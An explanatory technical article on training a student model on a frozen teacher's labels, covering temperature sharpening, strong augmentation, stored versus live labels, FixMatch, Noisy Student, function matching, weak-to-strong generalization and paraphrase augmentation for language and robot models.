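# Sharpening and strong augmentation when training on a frozen model's labels

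## What it means to train on a frozen model's labels

Most machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with the name of the object in them or sentences marked as friendly or hostile. Labelling takes time and money, and some of it requires a doctor or a lawyer. Developers therefore often use an existing model, the teacher, to write the labels and train another model, the student, on them. A company may do this to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. A laboratory may do it because it has 250 labelled images and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. AI safety researchers do it to practise for the harder problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

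A frozen teacher is a model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while a student model trains on its labels. Much of the best-known work on learning from a model's labels comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. There, the labelling model usually changes throughout training, and often it is the student itself. Two techniques from that field are just as easy to use with a frozen teacher, though they play a somewhat different role. Strong augmentation distorts an input heavily, for instance by blanking out a square of a picture, and keeps the label of the original. Sharpening makes the label more confident than the teacher's output.

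### Labels and the loss

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for cat. This full distribution is a soft label. The hard label is the most probable answer alone, dog, or equivalently a distribution with 1 on dog and 0 everywhere else. A number called the temperature (T) controls how sharp the label is. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the example becomes roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As T approaches 0 the label becomes hard, and above 1 it becomes flatter.

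Training then pushes the student's probabilities towards the label by lowering a loss, almost always the cross-entropy. For a label p and a student's output q it is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(k) ln q(k), summed over the possible answers k.

If the student outputs 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for fox and 0.2 for cat, its loss is 0.887 on the soft label and −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on the hard label. The soft-label loss reaches its minimum, 0.802, only when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student's soft-label loss is 0.085 above that minimum, and this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The hard-label loss falls towards zero as the student's probability for dog rises towards 1.

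Training can also mix in true labels. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) defines the student's loss as a weighted sum of a term for the true labels and a term for the teacher's. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for language models, where the answer is the next word or word fragment (token). Both groups set the weight of the true labels to zero in their main experiments, so that whatever the student learned came from the teacher. The temperature in their formula rescales the teacher's and the student's outputs alike, so the best possible student still matches the teacher exactly. Sharpening rescales only the label, so the best possible student no longer does.

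The student's target also depends on when the teacher computes its label. The frozen teacher computes stored labels once per input, and training reuses them whatever distorted version of the input the student gets. It computes live labels afresh on the same distorted version that the student gets. Suppose the dog photograph now has its colours inverted and a grey square over the head, and the teacher gives this version 0.5 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Those values become the student's target if the labels are live, whereas a stored label would still give 0.7 for dog. Live labels require one pass through the teacher at every training step, and they are the basis of the practice called function matching.

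### Stronger, equal and weaker teachers

In the oldest and most common use, distillation, the teacher is better than the student. Stanton and colleagues, for example, trained single image classifiers on the averaged output of several. Busbridge and colleagues ran distillations among language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. Below a compute threshold that grows with the student's size, though, distillation is more efficient, provided a teacher already exists or has other uses. A bigger teacher is not always more useful. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters improved by 4.3% on downstream tests when its teacher was the same size but had more training. Teachers of 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters, also trained on 300 billion tokens, gave improvements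 of 3.5% and 2.8%.

The teacher may also be an earlier copy of the student. A model trains on the available true labels and then labels new data, and a second model of the same design trains on those labels. This is called self-training, or self-distillation when the aim is to improve on the same data.

In weak-to-strong training, finally, the teacher is less capable than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned small language models on true labels, let them label held-out examples, and fine-tuned much larger models on the result. To judge the outcome they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the teacher and this ceiling that the student covers:

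PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that falls below its teacher gets a negative score. Because the PGR is a ratio, it does not measure the size of the gap. A teacher at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.5, but in that case a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy would change the PGR to 0 or 1.

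### FixMatch step by step

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) is a clear example of how semi-supervised learning uses both sharpening and strong augmentation. It reduced a series of complicated methods to a short recipe for image classification.

1. Take 64 labelled images, alter each one mildly (a random flip, a shift of up to 12.5%), and compute the ordinary cross-entropy against the true labels.
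2. Take 448 unlabelled images, alter each one equally mildly, and run the current model on them.
3. Where the model's highest probability is at least 0.95, turn its answer into a hard label. Ignore the other images for this step.
4. Distort the remaining images heavily, with random changes of colour, contrast and geometry followed by Cutout, which blanks out a square.
5. Run the model on the distorted versions, compute the cross-entropy against the hard labels from step 3, add it to the loss from step 1, and update the model.

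The mild and heavy alterations are called weak and strong augmentation. Few images pass the confidence threshold early in training, but more do as the model grows more confident, which creates an undesigned curriculum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch with 250 labelled images had an average error rate of 5.07% over five different choices of those images. A model trained only on the labelled images, with the same strong augmentation, had an error rate of 41.92%.

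Sohn and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time (an ablation study), using a single choice of 250 labelled images on which the full method made 4.84% errors. The threshold trades the quality of labels against their number:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept at the end | Wrong labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
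| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

The differences in test error between thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 are smaller than the standard deviation across different choices of labelled images (0.33 points), so they are weak evidence. The drop in quality at low thresholds is large enough to take seriously.

Temperature had much less effect. Sohn and colleagues replaced the hard label with a sharpened soft one and found no significant difference between values of T as long as a confidence threshold was in place. A likely reason is that a label that passes a threshold of 0.95 is already nearly hard, so sharpening changes it little. With two possible answers, for example, T = 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.95 to 0.997. The finding does not cover sharpening without a threshold, where labels with a confidence of 0.5 or 0.6 remain in the training set.

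Augmentation, by contrast, was essential. The error rose to 6.15% both without Cutout and with Cutout as the only distortion. When the model trained on weakly instead of strongly augmented images, its accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Strong augmentation in the labelling step made training diverge early, and no augmentation in that step made the model overfit its own predicted labels. Ordinary training settings also had a large effect. Raising the momentum of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error to 21.97%.

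### What changes when the teacher is frozen

In FixMatch, the same model produces a label and then immediately trains on it. With a frozen teacher, the model that produces the labels does not learn from them, which has three consequences.

A frozen model's labels don't improve as the student learns. At the end of the FixMatch run, only 3.47% of the labels in use were wrong, although a model trained on only the same 250 labelled images gets about 42% of the test set wrong. If that model had been frozen and used as the teacher, the student would have trained on its labels to the end. Semi-supervised methods try to avoid this by updating the teacher during training. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) builds the teacher from a running average of the student's weights, so the teacher follows the student's progress. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues,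 2020) updates the teacher according to how well the student does on labelled data. It illustrates the difference with a toy problem of 2,000 points, six of them labelled, that form two interlocking crescents. A fixed teacher learned a bad boundary from the six points and passed it on, and the student misclassified half the data. With feedback, the teacher's labels improved, and the student usually found the right boundary. *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) also objects that a fixed teacher "is not able to correct itself".

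On the other hand, a frozen model's errors don't reinforce themselves, because it doesn't train on its own labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes confirmation bias, a loop that threatens every model that does train on its own labels. The model labels an image wrongly, trains on the wrong label, becomes more confident in it, and then resists correction. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, plain self-labelling had an error rate of 11.40%. Adding mixup, which reduces overconfidence by blending pairs of images and their labels, lowered it to 7.16%. *Empirical Perspectives on One-Shot Semi-supervised Learning* (Smith and Conovaloff, 2020) shows the same loop in FixMatch trained with only one labelled image per class. In one run the model recognised 94.8% of dogs and no cats,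 and in another, with the same ten labelled images, it recognised 93.2% of cats and no dogs. Evidently a small early advantage for one class had grown until the model could not recognise the other.

A frozen teacher cannot get worse in this way. If it mistakes a tenth of the cats for dogs, it will mislabel that same tenth on the last day of training. This probably limits how far the FixMatch ablations apply to fixed labels. The collapse to 12% accuracy under weak augmentation looks like the result of a model training on its own worsening labels, and with fixed labels the same change would probably lower accuracy somewhat without destroying the model. Pham and colleagues also use the term "confirmation bias" for a student that learns a fixed teacher's mistakes, but there the error passes only from teacher to student and does not grow. "Inherited error" describes that case better, and "confirmation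 bias" is best kept for the loop.

Finally, there may be no true labels at all. Every FixMatch update includes 64 true labels, which help keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes. When Arazo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images and random batches of 100, each batch contained about one true label, and the error was 32.10% even with mixup. They therefore set a minimum number of true labels per batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that the accuracy of a model's own labels falls abruptly as true labels become scarce. Students of frozen teachers often train without any true labels, as in the experiments of Stanton, Busbridge, Burns and their respective colleagues. Because the teacher is frozen, the student's errors cannot feed back into its labels, but nothing in the training signal separates the teacher's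 right answers from its wrong ones. The student can correct the teacher's errors only through what it learned before, regularities in the data, or an assumption that the developer builds into the training.

### Why a perfect student gains nothing

The cross-entropy between a teacher's soft label p and the student's output q splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The term H(p) is the teacher's uncertainty (0.802 in the dog example), and training the student doesn't change it because the teacher is frozen. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when q is the same as p. The student therefore minimises its loss on an input by reproducing the teacher's output. With unlimited capacity and data, the best student does this on every input, so it also copies the teacher's errors. With hard labels, the best student gives the teacher's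 top answer everywhere with full confidence, so its accuracy is still the same as the teacher's.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove that a model training on its own labels may not improve, even with infinite data. With soft labels, the original model already minimises the loss, so training may never change it. With hard labels and no regularisation (no penalty or limit on the weights), scaling up the original weights gives the lowest loss without changing any decision. Burns and colleagues similarly conclude that, with a weak teacher, infinite training data should give "perfect imitation, and a PGR of zero".

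A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher on some inputs. To rise from the teacher's 60% accuracy to 75%, it must disagree on at least 15% of inputs, and the teacher errors it corrects must outnumber the correct labels it gets wrong by 15% of all inputs.

Experiments support the argument when conditions are close to its premises. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, reaching about 85% accuracy, and then trained an identical network on its labels for the 60,000 digits of the full training set and up to about 700,000 further characters. The student matched the teacher's answer on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate. With larger networks on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, the student at first did better than its identical teacher. As the researchers added artificial images to the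 training set, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues found the same in language models. Some students outperformed their teacher when the distillation data were limited, but as the data grew from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the advantage disappeared and the student's loss converged to the teacher's. Burns and colleagues observed that large students of much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

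The argument concerns gains over the teacher. A student with a much stronger teacher would do well to copy it perfectly, and when Stanton and colleagues used an average of three networks as the teacher, closer agreement went with better accuracy. Even so, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models. Training moves a student towards a perfect copy, but no real student has the unlimited data and capacity to get there. Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to match the teacher even when they could in principle, largely because the optimisation falls short. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

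Much recent theory is about which accidental departures from imitation help. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact answer for squared error and a linear student. The student inherits the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. If a teacher's squared error is 5, and 4 of that lies in directions the student cannot represent, the student is left with an error of 1, provided it can fully represent the truth. Its gain of 4 equals its misfit, the average squared difference between student and teacher. If the student cannot fully represent the truth, the resulting error is subtracted from the gain and can cancel it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extends the link between gain and misfit beyond squared error and drops several restrictive assumptions of earlier analyses.

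A student can also differ from its teacher because training stops early or data is limited. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case with abundant data in which the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose the benefit if training continues. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes settings in which a student that stops at the right moment has an error proportional to the square of the teacher's. Such a student suppresses the noise in the teacher's answers, but it cannot recover what the teacher was unable to represent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a linear model with no early stopping and no difference in capacity. There the student beats the teacher exactly when the number of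 teacher-labelled examples lies in a certain range. With too few examples the student misses the signal, and with too many it also picks up the teacher's noise. These results are for simplified models and don't give practitioners a rule for when to stop, since finding the best moment requires true labels.

Strong augmentation and sharpening are both deliberate departures from copying the teacher, and each relies on a different assumption. Under strong augmentation with stored labels, the student's target for a distorted photograph of a dog is the teacher's prediction on the clean photograph. If the teacher predicts "dog" on the clean version and "cat" on the distorted one, a student that fits the targets predicts "dog" on both and so differs from the teacher. The student improves on the teacher if the distortion leaves the correct answer unchanged and the teacher is right more often on clean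 inputs than on distorted ones. With live labels, the target is the teacher's prediction on the distorted photograph, so a student that fits the targets perfectly copies the teacher over a wider range of inputs.

Sharpening keeps the teacher's top answer and raises its probability. A student that fits sharpened labels perfectly makes the same decisions as the teacher, with more confidence. The student's accuracy can therefore differ from the teacher's only if something else, such as limited capacity or augmentation, prevents a perfect fit. Even then, sharpening improves accuracy only if the teacher's top answer is usually right, because it also raises the probability of wrong top answers. A confidence threshold drops the labels the teacher is less sure of and leaves the rest unchanged, on the assumption that the teacher's confidence tracks its accuracy. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues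 reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the teacher, on the assumption that the student is more often right in those cases.

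## Strong augmentation and the view the teacher labels

Strong augmentation relies on different assumptions when labels are stored than when they are live. A stored label stays correct only if the augmentation doesn't change the right answer. Covering a dog's head with a grey square usually doesn't change it, but cropping the image to just the lawn behind the dog does, and a student trained on that crop learns to label grass as a dog.

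With live labels, the developer does not have to assume anything about the correct answer. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's function, the rule that turns any image into a set of probabilities, and the picture of a lawn is one more input on which to compare the two. *What Makes a "Good" Data Augmentation in Knowledge Distillation* (2020) concludes that augmentation has to avoid extreme changes in ordinary training, but can use a much wider range of them when a teacher labels the altered image. Of the methods the paper compared, CutMix worked best. It pastes a rectangle of one image over part of another, so the stored label of either image would be partly wrong for the result.

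### Fixed, independent and matching views

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, compared the two procedures directly. Their teacher was a ResNet-152x2, an image classifier with 152 layers of double width. It is right on 83.0% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. Their student was a ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of the computation. It trained only on the teacher's probabilities, without true labels, in one of four settings:

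- With a fixed teacher, each image has one stored label. In the plainest version, teacher and student both get the whole image. In another, the teacher labels the centre of the image and the student gets a slightly different crop each time. In the heaviest, the stored label is the teacher's average output over 1,000 random crops, and the student gets random crops of the same heavy kind.
- With independent noise, teacher and student each get their own random crop.
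- With consistent teaching, both get the same random crop.
- With function matching, both get the same random crop after mixup has blended it with another image, in a proportion drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The teacher labels the blend.

When trained on 1,020 flower photographs for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), students with a fixed teacher or independent crops levelled off at a lower accuracy than students given the same view as the teacher. Function matching did best. The fixed-teacher students fitted their targets better, with a much lower training loss, but generalised worse. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, since Beyer and colleagues tried 80 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and temperature for each setting.

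The accuracy of the ResNet-50 student on ImageNet, in per cent, followed the same pattern:

| Epochs | Fixed teacher | Consistent teaching | Function matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73.75 | 74.95 | 73.89 |
| 300 | 77.76 | 80.08 | 80.30 |
| 600 | 77.99 | 80.63 | 81.17 |
| 1,200 | 78.11 | 81.15 | 81.54 |
| 4,800 | 77.56 | 81.58 | 82.18 |
| 9,600 | 76.95 | 81.76 | 82.31 |

Beyer and colleagues report that the fixed-teacher student starts to overfit at about 600 epochs. Its final accuracy was still 0.12 points higher in the 1,200-epoch run, but it fell by more than a point in the longest run. Its best accuracy was 78.11%, about the same as the 78.15% the same network reached when trained on ImageNet's human labels, even though the teacher was much stronger than the student network. With live labels instead of stored ones, the student came within 0.7 points of the teacher.

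This is hard to see in short runs. After 30 epochs, function matching led the fixed teacher by only 0.14 points and trailed consistent teaching by more than a point. A developer comparing the settings at that length would have little reason to compute labels live.

These results apply less broadly to strong augmentation than they appear to. The fixed-teacher students were trained on crops, without the heavy colour and contrast changes that FixMatch uses, and cropping is one of the augmentations most likely to remove the object entirely. The students also saw the same 1.28 million images thousands of times, which gives a network many chances to memorise a fixed set of targets.

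With live labels, however, a student can learn even from images unrelated to its task. Beyer and colleagues trained a student to recognise 37 breeds of pet using only photographs of food, each labelled with the teacher's probabilities over the breeds, although no breed could be correct. The student classified roughly 30% of the pets correctly, compared with about 3% for guessing. Pet photographs still worked best, and related images came close after longer training.

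### Higher accuracy without closer agreement

On three of the four small datasets, the longest-trained student of Beyer and colleagues matched or passed its teacher, with 91.06% against the teacher's 91.03% on pets and 87.20% against 86.24% on food. On flowers, it was still 0.9 points short after a million epochs. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the student copies the teacher faithfully, because two classifiers that are each right on 91% of the pets could disagree on 18% of them.

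Stanton and colleagues measured how often a student gives the same answer as its teacher. The teacher averaged five networks, the student was a single network of the same design, and both processed the same altered images from CIFAR-100. With mild flips and shifts, and a temperature of 4 on both outputs, the student and teacher agreed on 84.5% of test images. The best of the heavier policies, mixup at temperature 4, raised this to only 86%. Mixup and freshly generated artificial images gave the most accurate students but were not the best policies for agreement. Students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so much of the agreement probably exists because competent classifiers tend to be right about the same images.

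The optimisation fell further short of matching the teacher as the distortions got heavier. On the training images, the student matched the teacher almost perfectly under mild augmentation, and on 80% to 90% of images under rotations, vertical flips or colour changes. Combining all three lowered the figure to 60%, even when the student had the same design as a single-network teacher. Yet this combination produced better agreement on the test images than some policies that the student had fitted more closely. More varied inputs determine the teacher's function more fully, but they also make it harder to fit.

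Longer training helps only to a degree. In a separate test with a smaller network and mild augmentation, going from 300 to 5,000 epochs raised agreement on the training images from 78.95% to 83.3%. Images of random noise and photographs of house numbers lowered both accuracy and agreement. Beyer and colleagues likewise found that unrelated images work less well than images from the right domain.

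These measurements suggest that function matching only partly explains why augmentation with live labels works. If augmentation helped only by making the copy more faithful, the policies with the best accuracy would also have the best agreement, at least when the teacher is much better than the student. Some of the gain seems to come from regularisation, as it does in ordinary training. Faithful copying has a separate benefit for calibration, which is how well a student's confidence matches how often it is right. In these experiments, the student that agreed most with an averaged teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

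### A clean teacher and a distorted student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) succeeded with the opposite choice from Beyer and colleagues. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a teacher on ImageNet's labelled images.
2. Have the teacher label 300 million further images, undistorted. Keep those with a confidence above 0.3 and balance the classes, which leaves 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.
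3. Train a student of equal or larger size on both sets, with noise. Part of the noise is RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image distortions. The rest acts inside the network, where dropout switches off random units and stochastic depth skips random layers.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

After three rounds, their largest network reached 88.4% on ImageNet, against 85.5% for the same network trained on labelled images only. To measure the noise's contribution, the researchers ran a single round with a smaller network as both teacher and student, and removed the noise from the newly labelled images in stages. The teacher's accuracy was 84.0%. The student reached 85.1% with all the noise, 84.6% without augmentation, and 84.3% without any noise. Strong augmentation accounts for about half of the 1.1-point gain. In a version with 1.3 million unlabelled images and only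 mild augmentation, the full method gained 0.6 points, and the student without noise reached 83.2%, just below its teacher's 83.3%. These differences are only a few tenths of a point, but each removal lowered accuracy in both versions.

The students also became much more robust, as one would expect of networks trained to keep their answers under distortion. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for image classifiers, the largest network's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. On a test of artificial corruptions, its error measure fell from 47.5 to 30.0. RandAugment includes a few of the same operations as the corruption test, such as brightness changes, so that result slightly overstates the improvement, but the ImageNet-A result doesn't have this problem.

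The two groups' results are compatible because the groups had different goals for the student. Beyer and colleagues had a teacher almost five points better than anything their student could reach when trained on true labels, so the student improved as it copied the teacher more closely. Xie, Luong and colleagues had a student at least as large as its teacher, which could gain only by departing from it. The assumption that distorting an image doesn't change what it shows gave the student a way to do so.

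The amount of data matters too. Xie, Luong and colleagues used 130 million images and saw no sign in the training loss that their student was overfitting its stored labels. Beyer and colleagues trained their fixed-teacher students on at most 1.28 million images. Noisy Student also mixes true labels into training, while Beyer and colleagues used none.

In another ablation, adding noise to the teacher as well as the student lowered the student's accuracy from 85.1% to 84.4%. The result is weak evidence on the choice between stored and live labels, because the teacher labels the images before the student starts training, so the two did not share the same distortion. The setup resembles the independent noise of Beyer and colleagues.

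### Using both views, and the teacher's errors on distorted inputs

The two procedures can also run side by side. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-View Consistency Regularisation for Knowledge Distillation*, gave teacher and student a weakly and a strongly augmented version of every image and tried the possible pairings in the loss. On CIFAR-100, with a teacher at 79.42% and a student that reaches 72.50% without one, the student's accuracy was:

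| Pairings in the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher weak, student weak | 76.26% |
| Teacher strong, student strong | 76.75% |
| Teacher weak, student strong | 75.38% |
| Teacher strong, student weak | 74.10% |
| Both matching pairs | 77.39% |
| Both matching pairs, plus teacher weak and student strong | 78.11% |
| All four | 78.18% |

Both matching pairs beat both crossed pairs, as Beyer and colleagues would predict. With the matching pairs in place, also training the student to reproduce the teacher's clean-image answer on a distorted image added 0.72 points. Adding the reverse pairing, in which the teacher labels the distorted image, gained a negligible 0.07 more. All these students also trained on true labels. In a separate test without them, the full method still reached 77.82%, compared with 72.50% for the student alone, so the gain does not depend on true labels during distillation.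 The breakdown covers only one pair of networks, and the method also discards the teacher's least confident labels, so the pairings are not the only influence on the results.

Zhang and colleagues discard those labels because some of their strongly augmented images were almost unintelligible and the teacher mislabeled them. The main objection to live labels is that a distortion that makes an image harder for the student also makes it harder for the teacher, and the teacher's extra mistakes end up in the targets.

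How much the objection matters depends on the teacher's accuracy on clean and distorted images and on how often the distortion invalidates the correct answer. Suppose a teacher is right on 80% of clean images and 60% of distorted ones, and the distortion invalidates the correct answer in 10% of cases, whether or not the teacher was right. A stored label is then correct for the distorted image about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and a live label 60% of the time. Stored labels remain more accurate until the distortion invalidates the correct answer for a quarter of the images. With a stronger teacher that is right on 83% of clean images and 80% of distorted ones, live labels become more accurate once that share reaches about 4%.

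All else being equal, live labels are better if the teacher is robust, and stored labels are better if it is fragile. This calculation counts only top answers, and it matters most to a developer who wants correct targets. A wrong label on an unintelligible image does less harm when the developer wants a copy of the teacher, provided the student has the capacity to learn that label without getting worse on ordinary images.

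The damage from these errors also depends on the loss. *Heterogeneous Asymmetric Contrastive Distillation* (2026) trains the student on the relations among the teacher's outputs for a whole batch of images. Each output is the match for one image and a non-match for all the others, so a single unreliable output can distort the targets for the whole batch. The method therefore gives the teacher a moderately altered image and only the student a strongly altered one. This also means the teacher processes each image only once.

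Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation*, found that images strongly blended by mixup make the outputs too flat to carry much information about which classes resemble each other. Blending only a small share of each batch, such as a tenth, gave comparable or better students. They also found that a teacher trained with mixup is more accurate but produces worse students. In one comparison, a student reached 73.92% accuracy when both networks had trained with mixup and 74.98% when neither had. A developer using somebody else's frozen model can't control whether it was trained with mixup, and may not know.

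Another response is to choose distortions that barely change the teacher's output. *HARD* (2023) trains a separate network to alter the images and rewards it when the frozen teacher's output stays the same. The stored and live labels for these images are nearly identical, so the choice between them matters much less. However, the student becomes robust only to distortions that the teacher is already robust to.

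Heavy augmentation also causes label noise in ordinary training, where it makes some true labels wrong. *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation* (2020) uses a teacher's predictions to reduce this noise. If augmentation removes the dog from the frame, a teacher whose prediction reflects the change gives a better target than the human label "dog".

### Paraphrase and back-translation

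Text has no equivalent of the small shift or horizontal flip, which almost never changes what a photograph shows. The usual alterations are paraphrase and back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) made back-translation a standard tool for consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same output on altered versions of one input. Xie, Dai and colleagues translated English sentences into French and back, sampling the translations at random to get more varied wording. The model labelled the original sentence and then trained to give that label on the altered one. The labels came from the current model rather than a frozen teacher, but both methods assume that the altered example has the same correct label as the original, and the paper's theory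 requires this.

On Yelp-5, where the task is to predict a review's rating from one to five stars, a model trained on 2,500 labelled reviews had an error rate of 50.80%. Consistency training lowered it to 43.38% with randomly swapped words and to 41.35% with back-translation. On IMDb film reviews, where the model only has to tell praise from criticism, 20 labelled reviews were enough for an error rate of 4.20%, compared with 4.51% for the same group's model trained on all 25,000 labelled reviews.

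The benefit shrank as the starting model improved. The 4.20% error rate on IMDb came from a version of BERT that had already trained on unlabelled reviews, and its error rate without the method was 6.50%. On Yelp-5, the same kind of model's error rate fell only from 32.39% to 32.08%, while that of a network trained from scratch fell by nine points. A large pretrained model has already seen most ideas in many wordings, so it probably learns less from a paraphrase than an untrained image classifier learns from a distorted photograph.

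Back-translation also depends on the translator. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) found that random word replacement did as well as back-translation or better on film, restaurant and product reviews. On a task that involved scientific text, consistency training with back-translation scored 7.5 points below ordinary supervised training on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This was probably because the translation models had not been trained on scientific writing. Back-translation gives little control over which words it keeps, and a topic may depend on one keyword, so for topic classification Xie, Dai and colleagues replaced only uninformative words.

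*Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) uses something close to a frozen teacher. A model trained on a few examples wrote summaries for unlabelled documents, and another model trained on those summaries while keeping its output consistent between each document and its round-trip translation. The approach was very sensitive to the quality of the summaries, since consistency training spreads bad targets across wordings as readily as good ones.

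A paraphrase that looks harmless can also change the right answer. "Ann is at least five years older than Ben" and "Ann is more than five years older than Ben" contain the same number, but a question about the smallest possible age gap has a different answer for each. "I can't believe you did that!" and "I find it surprising that you did that" report the same event, but an emotion classifier should probably label only the first as anger. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) uses paraphrase for emotion classification on the grounds that it keeps the meaning, but that task requires the paraphrase to keep the emotion, which is not quite the same thing.

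A change that preserves the label and one that alters it sometimes differ by a single character. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests models on paraphrased mathematical problems, which keep the original answer, and on versions with changed numbers and a new answer. A language model writes the paraphrases under instructions to keep all numbers, formulas, units and conditions, and a program rejects any paraphrase whose numbers differ from the original's. The program would catch a 5 changed to a 6, but not "at least" changed to "more than".

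Checking automatically whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning is harder. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) had two language models check 250 machine-written paraphrases of people's social media posts. One flagged 2.4% as having lost the original context and the other flagged 8.0%, so the estimate depends heavily on which model does the checking. Both models may be too lenient, since *SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often accept paraphrases so long or abstract that they resemble riddles.

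An error rate of around 5% would matter little for a weak teacher, which is wrong far more often than that. But if a teacher is right 98% of the time, reusing its stored labels on such paraphrases could more than triple the number of wrong targets.

### Language models and robots since 2025

Current work on distilling language models uses both procedures, usually without comparing them. *Probing to Refine* (2026) lists the common ways to enlarge a training set using a teacher. In question rephrasing, the teacher rewords a question, and the student trains on the new wording with the original answer and reasoning as a stored label. In question augmentation, the teacher writes new, related questions, which have no stored answer to reuse.

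*Dist2ill* (2025) uses a language model to reword each question in four smaller datasets, which doubles their size. The teacher then answers the reworded questions itself, and the student trains only on the teacher's answers. If a rewording accidentally changes the question, the teacher answers the changed version, so the target is as good as its other answers. The method aims to pass on the teacher's uncertainty, and larger training sets made the student's confidence better calibrated.

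The clearest recent gains come from models that control robots. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) distils a student with fewer than a billion parameters that turns camera images and a written command into movements. Its training tasks use only 40 commands, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of each and substituted one 80% of the time. Without the paraphrases, the student lost 12.3 points on a test with reworded commands but nothing on the six tests that changed something else, so the augmentation protected it only against the kind of change it was trained on. One paraphrase replaces "black bowl" with "dark bowl", which would be ambiguous if the table also held a dark blue bowl.

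*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found an even larger effect in a bigger model of the same type. Reworded commands cut the original model's success rate by 38.0 points. After training on varied wordings with an unchanged target, the model scored 2.0 points higher on reworded commands, with a margin of error that includes zero. Adding an explicit penalty for giving different outputs on two wordings of the same command brought no further measurable improvement.

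They also checked whether the model, in learning to ignore wording, had learned to ignore the command altogether. When given a wrong command, it completed the original task in less than 3% of trials, so it was still using the command. Both robot studies provide little evidence about a weak teacher and a strong student, and an attempt to use rephrased inputs in that setting failed.

A student language model also alters its own inputs. It writes its answer one token at a time, so after a slip it has to continue from a text that the teacher would not have written. Generalised knowledge distillation trains the student on this kind of input. The student writes some of the training texts, and the teacher labels them live, giving its probabilities for the next token at every position. The older sequence-level method trains on texts the teacher wrote in advance, so its labels are stored and hard.

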